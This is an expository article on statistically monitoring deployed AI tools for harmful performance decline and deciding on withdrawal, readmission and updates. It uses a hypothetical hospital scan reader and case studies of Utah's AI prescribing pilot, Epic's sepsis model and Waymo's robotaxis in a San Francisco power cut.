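1. The user chooses the tolerated degradation ε and the acceptable probability of a false alarm δ, such as 5%.
2. From the validation cases, the user calculates an upper confidence bound *U* on the nominal error rate. The chance that the true rate lies above *U* is at most δ/2.
3. After each new case or batch, the user calculates a lower confidence bound *L* on the average error rate since monitoring began. The chance that *L* is ever above the true average, at any time, is also at most δ/2.
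4. The alarm sounds as soon as *L* > *U* + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so its total probability is at most δ, however long monitoring continues. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, as long as cases are independent and the error on a single case has a maximum.

The third step is difficult because an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. One way to get a bound that is valid at every sample size uses an imaginary gambler, who bets on misses at odds that would be fair if the miss rate were *r*. If the true rate is *r* or lower, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 40. So if the gambler wins that much, *r* is implausibly low. With δ at 5%, *L* is the lowest *r* at which the gambler has never multiplied the stake by 40. This version assumes a constant error rate, and Podkopaev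 and Ramdas use a different bound when the rate may drift.

The second step can let the tool cross the floor without triggering the alarm. In their simulations, 1,000 validation cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points between the measured error rate and *U*. With the same margin, the scan reader's alarm would sound only when *L* exceeded 5% + 2.5% + 5% = 12.5%, so a tool that missed 12% of bleeds could stay in use indefinitely. The hospital can avoid this by testing against its absolute floor. The alarm then sounds when *L* exceeds 10%, regardless of uncertainty about nominal performance.

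On simulated data with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the test detected harmful shifts sooner when it used bounds that adapted to how much the errors varied than when it used a simpler bound that didn't. It also consistently detected a gradual decline as the share of positive cases rose from 25% to 85%, in steps of 10 points after every 200 cases.

The researchers then gave a small neural network, trained on clean handwritten digits, batches of 50 digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, a system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers measured how often the set left out the right one. Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently raised this rate by more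 than the tolerated 5 points. These experiments support the case for measuring errors directly, since people could not have reliably judged which changes mattered by looking at the images. However, the researchers gave the test the true answer for every image.

### When few true answers are available

A hospital rarely has so much information. Suppose its scan reader processes 200 head scans a day, and one in ten shows a bleed. The reader's misses are among the 180 or so scans it doesn't flag. Suppose also that the hospital can't rely on routine reading to find them, so staff carefully reread a random tenth of the unflagged scans. Even if they catch every bleed in that tenth, the hospital needs about 140 days for an 80% chance of showing that a true miss rate of 15% is worse than the floor allows. It would need 13 days if it knew which scans showed bleeds.

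Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test for systems that get no true answers in use. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. Using labelled validation data, they choose a cutoff above which the second model flags a case as a likely large error. In use, they count flags and rely on the inequality

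share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly.

Nobody can tell which flags are wrong once the system is in use, so the method uses the share of scans wrongly flagged at validation. Suppose the second model flags 8% of scans at validation, including 3% of all scans that it flags wrongly, and later flags 15%. The method subtracts the 3% to estimate that at least 12% of scans now have large errors, before allowing for chance.

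The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that wrong flags don't become more common, averaged over the time in use. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic data. But a benign change that shouldn't trigger an alarm, such as a new scanner, could make easy scans look unusual and so raise the number of wrong flags. The second model also uses only the inputs, so the number of flags doesn't change if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, as when doctors redefine sepsis.

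Counting flags can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. In tests on four tabular datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Counting flags still detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have classed as harmful using the true answers, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

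Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. They introduced each shift at observation 3,300. The flag-counting method raised an alarm at observation 3,727 on average. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of harmful shifts. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Even so, a hospital shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm from such a monitor as evidence that its tool is safe.

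Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true answers with many from another model. Suppose the other model's answers put a tool's error rate at 9% on 1,500 unchecked cases. On 100 cases checked by people, that model's answers put the rate at 8%, while the true answers put it at 11%. That model's answers understate the rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 12%.

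This correction is right on average however bad the other model is, so a bad model slows detection but doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms. Zhang and colleagues rely less on machine answers when those answers have recently been a poor guide to the true errors. However, the checked cases must come from the same population as the unchecked ones. If a hospital checks only the scans that worry someone, the correction will be wrong.

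In their experiments, each time step supplied one true answer and 15 machine answers.

| Task | True risk passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of answer | Alarm with true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

On the image task, a method that used no true answers raised no alarm during the test. The combined method cut the delay by 20% for images, to 160 steps, and by 12% for the language model, to 220 steps. This is useful, but the delays were still long, even with a fairly high allowed false-alarm probability of 25%. On the language task, the quality of the machine answers also mattered. The average alarm came at step 450 with the strongest of five labelling models and at step 509 with the weakest.

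### A long good record delays the alarm

All three methods test the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the scan reader misses 5% of bleeds for 300 days and then suddenly starts to miss 15%. After *d* more days, its average miss rate is

(300 × 5% + *d* × 15%) / (300 + *d*),

which reaches 10% only when *d* is 300. By then the tool has missed 900 bleeds since the decline began. Had the hospital withdrawn it immediately, the harm would have been equivalent to 600. The alarm would come later still, since the lower bound has to pass 10% as well as the average.

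In general, after *n* good days the average reaches the floor in

*n* × (floor − old rate) / (new rate − floor)

days. Even a jump to 35% would take 60 days to show up in the average after 300 good ones. After 600 good days, it would take 120. The longer the tool has worked well, the longer it can work badly before the alarm sounds.

The mathematics is correct, because the average is below 10% during that time. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to detect persistent degradation, and they distinguish their approach from tests of the error rate at each moment. However, last year's good results don't help a hospital patient whose bleed the tool misses today.

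As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that began on the day of the decline has no earlier good results to dilute the bad ones. However, the scheme's guarantee is weaker than a single test's. If δ is 5%, a single test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a new test every day, the scheme guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ days, which is 20 days.

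To guarantee a year, the hospital would need to set δ at 1/365, or about 0.27%. A stricter test needs more evidence, which delays detection. In a simplified case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the delay grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), so this change would roughly double it.

Factories have long used similar methods to detect faults in production. Caldwell (2013), in *Robust Resilience*, argues that measures of resilience should be linked to statistical process control, the discipline from which these methods come. One of them is the cumulative sum chart. For the scan reader, staff could keep a score that starts at zero and

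- rises by ln(15/10), or 0.405, for each bleed the tool misses;
- falls by ln(90/85), or 0.057, for each bleed it finds, but never goes below zero.

The score stays close to zero while the tool misses 5% of bleeds and rises by about 0.24 a day if the tool misses 15%. If the alarm sounds at a score of 8.9, which is ln(7,300), a false alarm takes at least 7,300 bleeds, or a year, on average, even if the true miss rate is exactly 10%. The chart would detect the jump to 15% in about five weeks, however long the tool had worked well beforehand.

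The chart's weakness is that someone has to choose the size of decline it is designed to detect. If the tool's miss rate settled at 12%, the deductions for bleeds found would slightly outweigh the additions for misses, and the alarm might not sound for a very long time. The hospital could run a second chart for smaller declines, but it would have two sources of false alarms.

### Which side has to prove its case

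These tests assume that the tool is acceptable and keep it running until the evidence shows otherwise. They limit the probability of a false alarm but not the probability of missing a real decline. A safety rule could reverse this by letting the tool run only while the evidence shows that it is acceptable.

The two rules need different amounts of evidence. For a single check with a 5% chance of wrongly reaching the conclusion it tests for and an 80% chance of correctly reaching it, the number of bleeds needed is approximately

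*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the floor and *p*₁ is the true miss rate. With a 10% floor and 20 bleeds a day:

| True miss rate | What the hospital has to show | Bleeds needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | The tool is worse than the floor | About 250 | 13 |
| 12% | The tool is worse than the floor | About 1,470 | 74 |
| 8% | The tool is better than the floor | About 1,300 | 66 |
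| 5% | The tool is better than the floor | About 185 | 10 |

If the hospital has to prove that the tool is unacceptable, a tool that misses 12% of bleeds will probably run for more than two months. Over 1,470 bleeds, its extra harm compared with the fallback is equivalent to about 29 missed bleeds. The hospital detects a tool that misses 15% after about 250 bleeds, when the extra harm is equivalent to about 13. A modest decline can therefore do more total harm than a severe one. The alarm level is based on two weeks for detection and withdrawal, which is too optimistic for small declines.

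Now suppose the hospital requires proof of adequacy every 10 days. The tool passes if it misses no more than 11 of 185 bleeds. A tool with a true miss rate of 12% would fail the first check about 99% of the time. But a tool that misses 8%, which is still better than the fallback, would fail about four times out of five. Even an undamaged tool that misses 5% would fail one check in five, or about once every 50 days.

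More data would reduce these failures. With checks every 20 days, each covering 400 bleeds, an undamaged tool would fail about 1% of checks, or about one every five and a half years. A hospital with two bleeds a day instead of 20 would need 200 days for a check of that size, so it couldn't require continuing proof based on its own data alone. It would have to pool results with similar hospitals, even though pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

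Neither rule is better in general, because the floor here is the break-even point. Wrongly keeping a tool that misses 12% does about as much daily harm as wrongly withdrawing one that misses 8%. The choice should depend on how much of the earlier evidence still applies. If the tool has a long good record and nothing has changed, it seems reasonable to keep it until a test shows harm. If the hospital has just moved outside the robustness range, for instance by installing an untested type of scanner, the old record is weak evidence of performance on the new scans, and the tool should be kept only if tests show that it works on them.

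The hospital can apply both standards by calculating upper and lower confidence bounds on the current miss rate. If the lower bound is above 10%, the tool is unacceptable. If the upper bound is below 10%, it is adequate. If 10% lies between the bounds, the hospital doesn't know which is true, and it could pay for extra second readings until it can tell. It should set a time limit in advance, because otherwise the tool will in practice stay in use while the question is undecided.

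### Late answers and answers the tool has changed

These calculations assume that the hospital soon learns the truth about each bleed. If missed bleeds take two weeks to come to light, the 13 days needed to detect a 15% miss rate become about 27. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle answers that arrive late in batches, but the hospital can confirm a bleed the same day if the tool found it, whereas a missed one may surface only when the patient returns. If staff count every case as soon as they know the answer, the tool will always seem to perform better on the latest scans than it did. They should count a week's scans only after all of them have had the same follow-up time.

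Some answers never arrive, and the tool's own advice can affect which ones do. Suppose the hospital learns of a bleed only if a radiologist reports it. As before, radiologists wrongly dismiss 2% of the bleeds the tool flags. Bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist miss never enter the records. The recorded miss rate is then too low:

| True miss rate | Recorded, if radiologists overlook 40% of the tool's misses | Recorded, if they overlook 80% |
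|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

A tool that misses 15% of bleeds would appear to be within its 10% floor even with fairly vigilant radiologists. If they had come to trust it, it would appear to miss fewer bleeds than it did at validation. More data would make a statistical test's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The hospital can correct this with the unaided readings it already needs to check its fallback, provided that radiologists read a random sample of scans. The tool's miss rate among the bleeds they find will be right on average if their misses are unrelated to the tool's, but still somewhat too low if both tend to miss the same small bleeds.

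When people act on a system's prediction, they can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a sepsis model raises 150 alarms, and 100 of those patients would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents 40 of these cases, only 60 of the 150 alarms will look correct. The share of correct alarms seems to fall from 67% to 40% because the alarms led to treatment that worked. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment to measure the model, but it can ask doctors to judge from the records whether each alarm was justified at the time.

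### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that physicians would review its work in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes each stage. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. In the third, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot covers topical treatments for adults and runs for a year.

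Utah requires companies to justify any reduction in supervision of their AI. Pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To move to after-the-fact review, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the rules that block it from treating certain patients, such as pregnant women. There is also a somewhat stricter first stage, in which two physicians approve each prescription, and a last stage with monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. After a severe adverse event, every prescription immediately returns to human review, without any statistical test.

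How much can these numbers prove? If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3.0%, or about 1 in 34 |
| 500 | Above 0.6%, or about 1 in 167 |
| 600 | Above 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |

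An AI that made a serious error in one case in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without one. Ruling out that error rate would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The calculation treats cases as independent. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) measures the stages in prescriptions instead of patients, so the evidence would be weaker if some patients received several similar prescriptions.

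The evidence for hard stops is much weaker, because only patients who should trigger one can show whether the AI would miss it. If 5% of patients should trigger a hard stop, only five of 100 patients would. Handling all five correctly would rule out only miss rates above 45%. With 500 patients, 25 should trigger one, and handling all 25 correctly would rule out miss rates above 11%. The company could get better evidence by testing the rules on invented patients before the pilot.

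A system can also pass the agreement benchmark by luck. One that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching at least 95 out of 100. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness. *Healthcare AI*, a state presentation to Utah's medical licensing board, reported that in an earlier prescription-refill pilot run by the company Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a disagreement may be the physician's mistake. A physician who approves a prescription that the AI has already written may also overlook an error in it.

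The refill pilot also led to a dispute over the burden of proof. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the AI had to show consistent safety in each phase before the next could begin. This answer is reasonable for the first phase, when physicians can stop a bad refill before it reaches the pharmacy. It is weaker once the AI sends refills directly, because an error can then reach a patient before anyone reviews it.

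The state later tightened the rule for moving the refill pilot to its second phase. The original rule required 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely prescribed drug could have advanced with almost no evidence. Each group of medications now needs 250 of its own, and 250 cases without a serious error would rule out serious error rates above 1.2% in that group.

Later monitoring will be much less sensitive. Suppose the acne AI eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error in every 1,000. A 10% audit would then come across a serious error only about once every ten months, so the state would depend mainly on patients, pharmacists and physicians to report the others.

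## Withdrawing the system and returning it to service

After an alarm, the hospital can leave its scan reader on, limit what it reads, have people check more of its work, or switch it off everywhere. Each response puts a different load on the fallback.

| Response | What happens to the tool | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | It reads only scans still within its robustness range | Read the excluded scans |
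| Add human review | It reads every scan, and a second radiologist checks its work | Supply enough readers for the checks |
| Suspend | It runs silently, and staff don't see its results | Read every scan for days or weeks |
| Withdraw | It leaves service until a repaired version qualifies | Read every scan for as long as the repair takes |

Restriction can be better than both extremes. Suppose the hospital uses Model A and the new protocol's share of bleeds has reached 60%. The tool then misses 10% of bleeds, and the fallback is equivalent to a 10% miss rate, so switching it off would gain nothing. But it still misses only 4% on the old protocol. If the hospital keeps it for those scans and radiologists read the others unaided, the combined rate is

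40% × 4% + 60% × 10% = 7.6%.

This works only if staff know what caused the decline and can recognize the affected scans in advance. Here they can, because the scanner records the protocol.

Human review can help even when the cause of the degradation is unknown, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose the tool misses 12% of bleeds, and radiologists overlook 40% of those and wrongly dismiss 2% of the bleeds it flags. The hospital then misses 6.6% of all bleeds. If a second radiologist reads every unflagged scan and overlooks 40% of the bleeds the first one overlooked, the figure falls to 3.7%. It would fall less if both radiologists tended to overlook the same small bleeds. About 180 scans a day go unflagged, so at five minutes each, the second readings take 15 hours a day.

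The hospital's first response depends on what it knows. If scans have moved outside the robustness range, it can restrict the tool before measuring any harm. If the evidence is inconclusive, extra review protects patients in the meantime. If the tool performs clearly below the floor and nobody knows why, the hospital should suspend it.

### The risks of switching off

Withdrawal can cause harm even when the alarm was right. The 10% floor rests on an audit of unaided radiologists and an estimate of the harm from delay, and both apply only if the radiologists can keep up. Suppose they can read only 190 of each day's 200 scans without the tool. After two weeks, 140 scans are waiting, and each new one waits about 18 hours. By then, keeping a tool that misses 12% of bleeds might have been safer. A one-hour rehearsal wouldn't reveal this, because the backlog takes days to build.

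Withdrawing the tool on a false alarm also does harm. If its true miss rate for bleeds is 5%, each day without it does as much harm as one missed bleed.

Some systems can't safely stop in the middle of a task. A scan reader can stop between scans, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane blocks the road. The specification for a system like the car has to include a safe state, such as being parked out of traffic, and a way to reach it when many other systems are trying to do the same.

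### The readmission rule

The hospital should readmit a repaired tool only when it has good evidence that the tool's miss rate is below a recovery threshold stricter than both the 10% floor and the 8% alarm level. Similarly, a cloudy lake clears only at a lower nutrient level than the one that clouded it. If the recovery threshold were 10%, a tool with a 9% miss rate could qualify, set off the alarm and be withdrawn again, and each switch disrupts the radiologists' work. With a threshold of 7%, a readmitted tool's miss rate can rise by at least one percentage point before it reaches the alarm level.

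To gather the evidence, the hospital can run the tool silently on current scans, so that it has no influence on care. The same sample-size method as for detection gives the length of the trial. If the repaired tool really misses 5% of bleeds, an 80% chance of passing requires:

| Miss rate to rule out | Bleeds needed | Days | Harm from waiting, in missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | About 185 | 10 | 10 |
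| 7% or more | About 910 | 46 | 46 |

The stricter threshold makes switching in and out less likely, but it keeps a good tool out of use for five more weeks. A staged return avoids most of that delay. After the 10-day trial, the tool returns to use with a second radiologist reading the unflagged scans, and the hospital keeps counting until it reaches 910 bleeds. The silent trial needs these second readings anyway, to find the tool's misses. The second reader shouldn't see the tool's results, or the count will be too favourable to the tool.

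The trial also has to include whatever made the tool fail. If the new protocol was the cause, the hospital needs about 185 bleeds scanned under that protocol. Collecting them takes about 15 days if 60% of scans use the new protocol (12 bleeds a day), but three months if only 10% do (two a day). In the second case, the hospital would do better to borrow scans from one that has already changed protocol.

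Allowing repeated attempts weakens the test because a tool that misses too many bleeds is more likely to pass eventually. To pass the 10-day trial, a tool must miss no more than 11 of 185 bleeds. A tool with a true miss rate of 9% has about a 9% chance of passing a single trial, but a 60% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the hospital allows only two attempts after each repair, that tool has a 17% chance of passing, compared with 96% for a tool with a true miss rate of 5%.

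### When a temporary withdrawal becomes permanent

The hospital can rely on the fallback only for a limited time. At 0.6 extra missed bleeds a day, unaided radiologists would reach the example tolerance of 14 in about 23 days. A week of repairs and a 10-day trial would lead to about 10 extra missed bleeds, while a week of repairs and a 46-day trial would lead to 32. The hospital therefore can't require the longer trial before any return unless it strengthens the fallback. Adding enough readers to cut the unaided miss rate to 6% would reduce the total for the repairs and longer trial to 11.

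When the time limit runs out, staff will be under pressure to put the tool back into service, although the evidence for it will be no better than it was the day before. The hospital should instead have to decide what to do about the fallback. It can pay for enough radiologists to work without AI, or buy a different tool.

Withdrawal should become permanent if the supplier can't find the cause, if the tool fails its permitted attempts after a second repair, or if the conditions in which it worked no longer exist. For example, once every scanner uses the new protocol, Model A misses 14% of bleeds, and waiting won't change that. Withdrawal should also become permanent if the fallback improves so much that the tool no longer adds anything.

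### Losing performance through approved updates

A repaired model is an update, and updates can make a tool worse even when the data stay the same. Suppose the hospital accepts any new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the one it replaces. Five updates can then raise the miss rate from 5% to 10%, using up all the tolerated degradation even though each update passes. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly less effective than the one before.

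In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated rules that approve updates automatically, as a manufacturer might under a change control plan. They judged each version by its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

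The required improvement doesn't prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that was lowered alternated from one update to the next. After two such updates, both are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives average sensitivity at the end of each simulation; the results for specificity were almost the same.

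| Each update has to be acceptable compared with | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| The version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing new versions with the one in use allowed bio-creep. Comparing them with the original prevented bio-creep when the original was good, but when the original was weak, almost any version passed and the tool could lose its later gains. Only comparing them with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

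That rule also limits mistakes due to chance, since a supplier that submits enough bad updates will eventually get one through. Feng and colleagues gave the rule an error budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. A variant that adds to the budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark gave similar results.

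The protection slows down good updates. When every proposed version was 4 points better than the last approved one on both measures, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% under the strict rule, 77.1% when updates were compared with the version in use, and 79.0% when every update was accepted.

The rule failed when the ranking of versions kept changing over time. It ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, because bad versions looked better at particular moments. This is a serious limitation, since a hospital often needs an update precisely because its data have changed. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before relying on the rule. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examines how to design approval rules for shifting data.

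Testing the scan reader against a fixed reference also takes fewer cases. Ruling out a total loss of 2.5 points from the best version so far takes about 1,200 bleeds, whereas ruling out a one-point loss at each update would take about 7,500 per version, a year's supply. The hospital should keep that best version and run it silently beside each new candidate on the same current scans. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

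### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, the health records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's writers led the hospital's clinical AI committee, which made the decision.

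*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported too many of them. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. Michigan therefore acted on the burden of alerts, which staff could see at once, rather than on a measured fall in performance.

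The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of alerts were correct. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63, where random scoring would give 0.5. Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

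Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low alert score, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before use. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

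The argument about the alert score is weak. A higher score would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis, and the AUC already covers every possible cutoff. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they show what the model added to ordinary care. The model provided that benefit to one patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. Whether this is better than no model depends on how many false alerts do as much harm as one late diagnosis. Setting the scan reader's break-even floor requires the same kind of judgement.

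Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side measured sepsis. Epic used billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Namkoong and colleagues cite the model as an example of poor performance under distribution shift, but calculating the tolerable shift from Epic's data could not have revealed a fault in Epic's definition of sepsis.

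Other evaluations found that results depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version of the Epic sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other health conditions. This begins to define a robustness range by identifying conditions under which performance falls, but it sets no limits on them.

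Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospitals would have needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37. At Michigan, 13% of alerts at its threshold would have been correct.

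All four systems had used the first version for alerts until they adopted the second, so Michigan must have switched the first version back on before November 2024. The study gives no date for its return and no test that it had to pass. A clean trial was also hard to run. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. They ran the old version silently while the new one was in use, so the new alerts could have affected which patients doctors tested and treated.

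Michigan had parts of a specification: a published performance figure from the developer, ordinary clinical care as a fallback, nurses who could raise an alarm, and a committee with the authority to act. The published accounts describe no performance floor, robustness range or recovery threshold. A stated range would probably have led to earlier action in 2020. A rule that untested conditions lie outside the range would have covered COVID-19 patients from the first admission, even though nobody could have listed the disease in advance. The hospital could then have muted alerts for those patients and left them on for everyone else.

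A range wouldn't have helped with the results from 2018 and 2019, when the patients were ordinary. For those, the hospital needed to measure nominal performance itself before relying on the alerts, and to compare the result with a floor. Ranges can also exclude many patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan this rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

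### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

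| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail, and cars cross them without notable problems |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

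Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Because of the remaining stops, people still had to retrieve at least 63 cars, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

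The cars could mostly handle dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The fallback to remote staff failed because too many cars needed it at once. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so the figures in this example are invented. If remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute, 9 requests a minute create no lasting backlog, but at 12 a minute the backlog grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 12 minutes for an answer.

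Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and it says they worked in smaller power cuts. In effect, it had added human review without matching the number of reviewers to the size of the fleet. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the result an "operational management failure". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that after an earthquake or during a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block the people trying to help.

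It's also unclear what triggered the suspension. Waymo says it paused the service as the power cut persisted and officials urged people to stay off the streets. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive that day and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. If the call was decisive, the city was in effect telling Waymo when to withdraw its cars.

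Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a regionwide power cut no longer need to contact remote staff about dark signals. This reduces the load on remote staff by letting the cars decide more for themselves, so safety depends on how well the cars judge a dark junction alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they judge well, but remote staff had confirmed an unknown share of them.

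Before the power cut, Waymo had a fallback, approved operating conditions, crews to retrieve cars and the ability to suspend service. California also had a standard measure of stoppages. Waymo's account includes no limit on stoppages or unanswered requests, and no performance standard that the cars had to meet before returning to service. Waymo resumed service where the power was back. Restricting the cars to familiar conditions was reasonable, but they would still have the same weakness in the next power cut.

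A stated range would have been more useful here than at Michigan, provided that it included the size of the outage. Dark signals were a known condition, and the cars could cross intersections that had them, but Waymo had no limit on how many cars could meet them at once before remote staff fell behind. The first signals failed five hours before the backlog, so a limit based on the number of dark signals and cars could have prompted Waymo to bring cars in while traffic was still moving. Waymo could have estimated the limit beforehand by simulating a surge of requests to remote staff.

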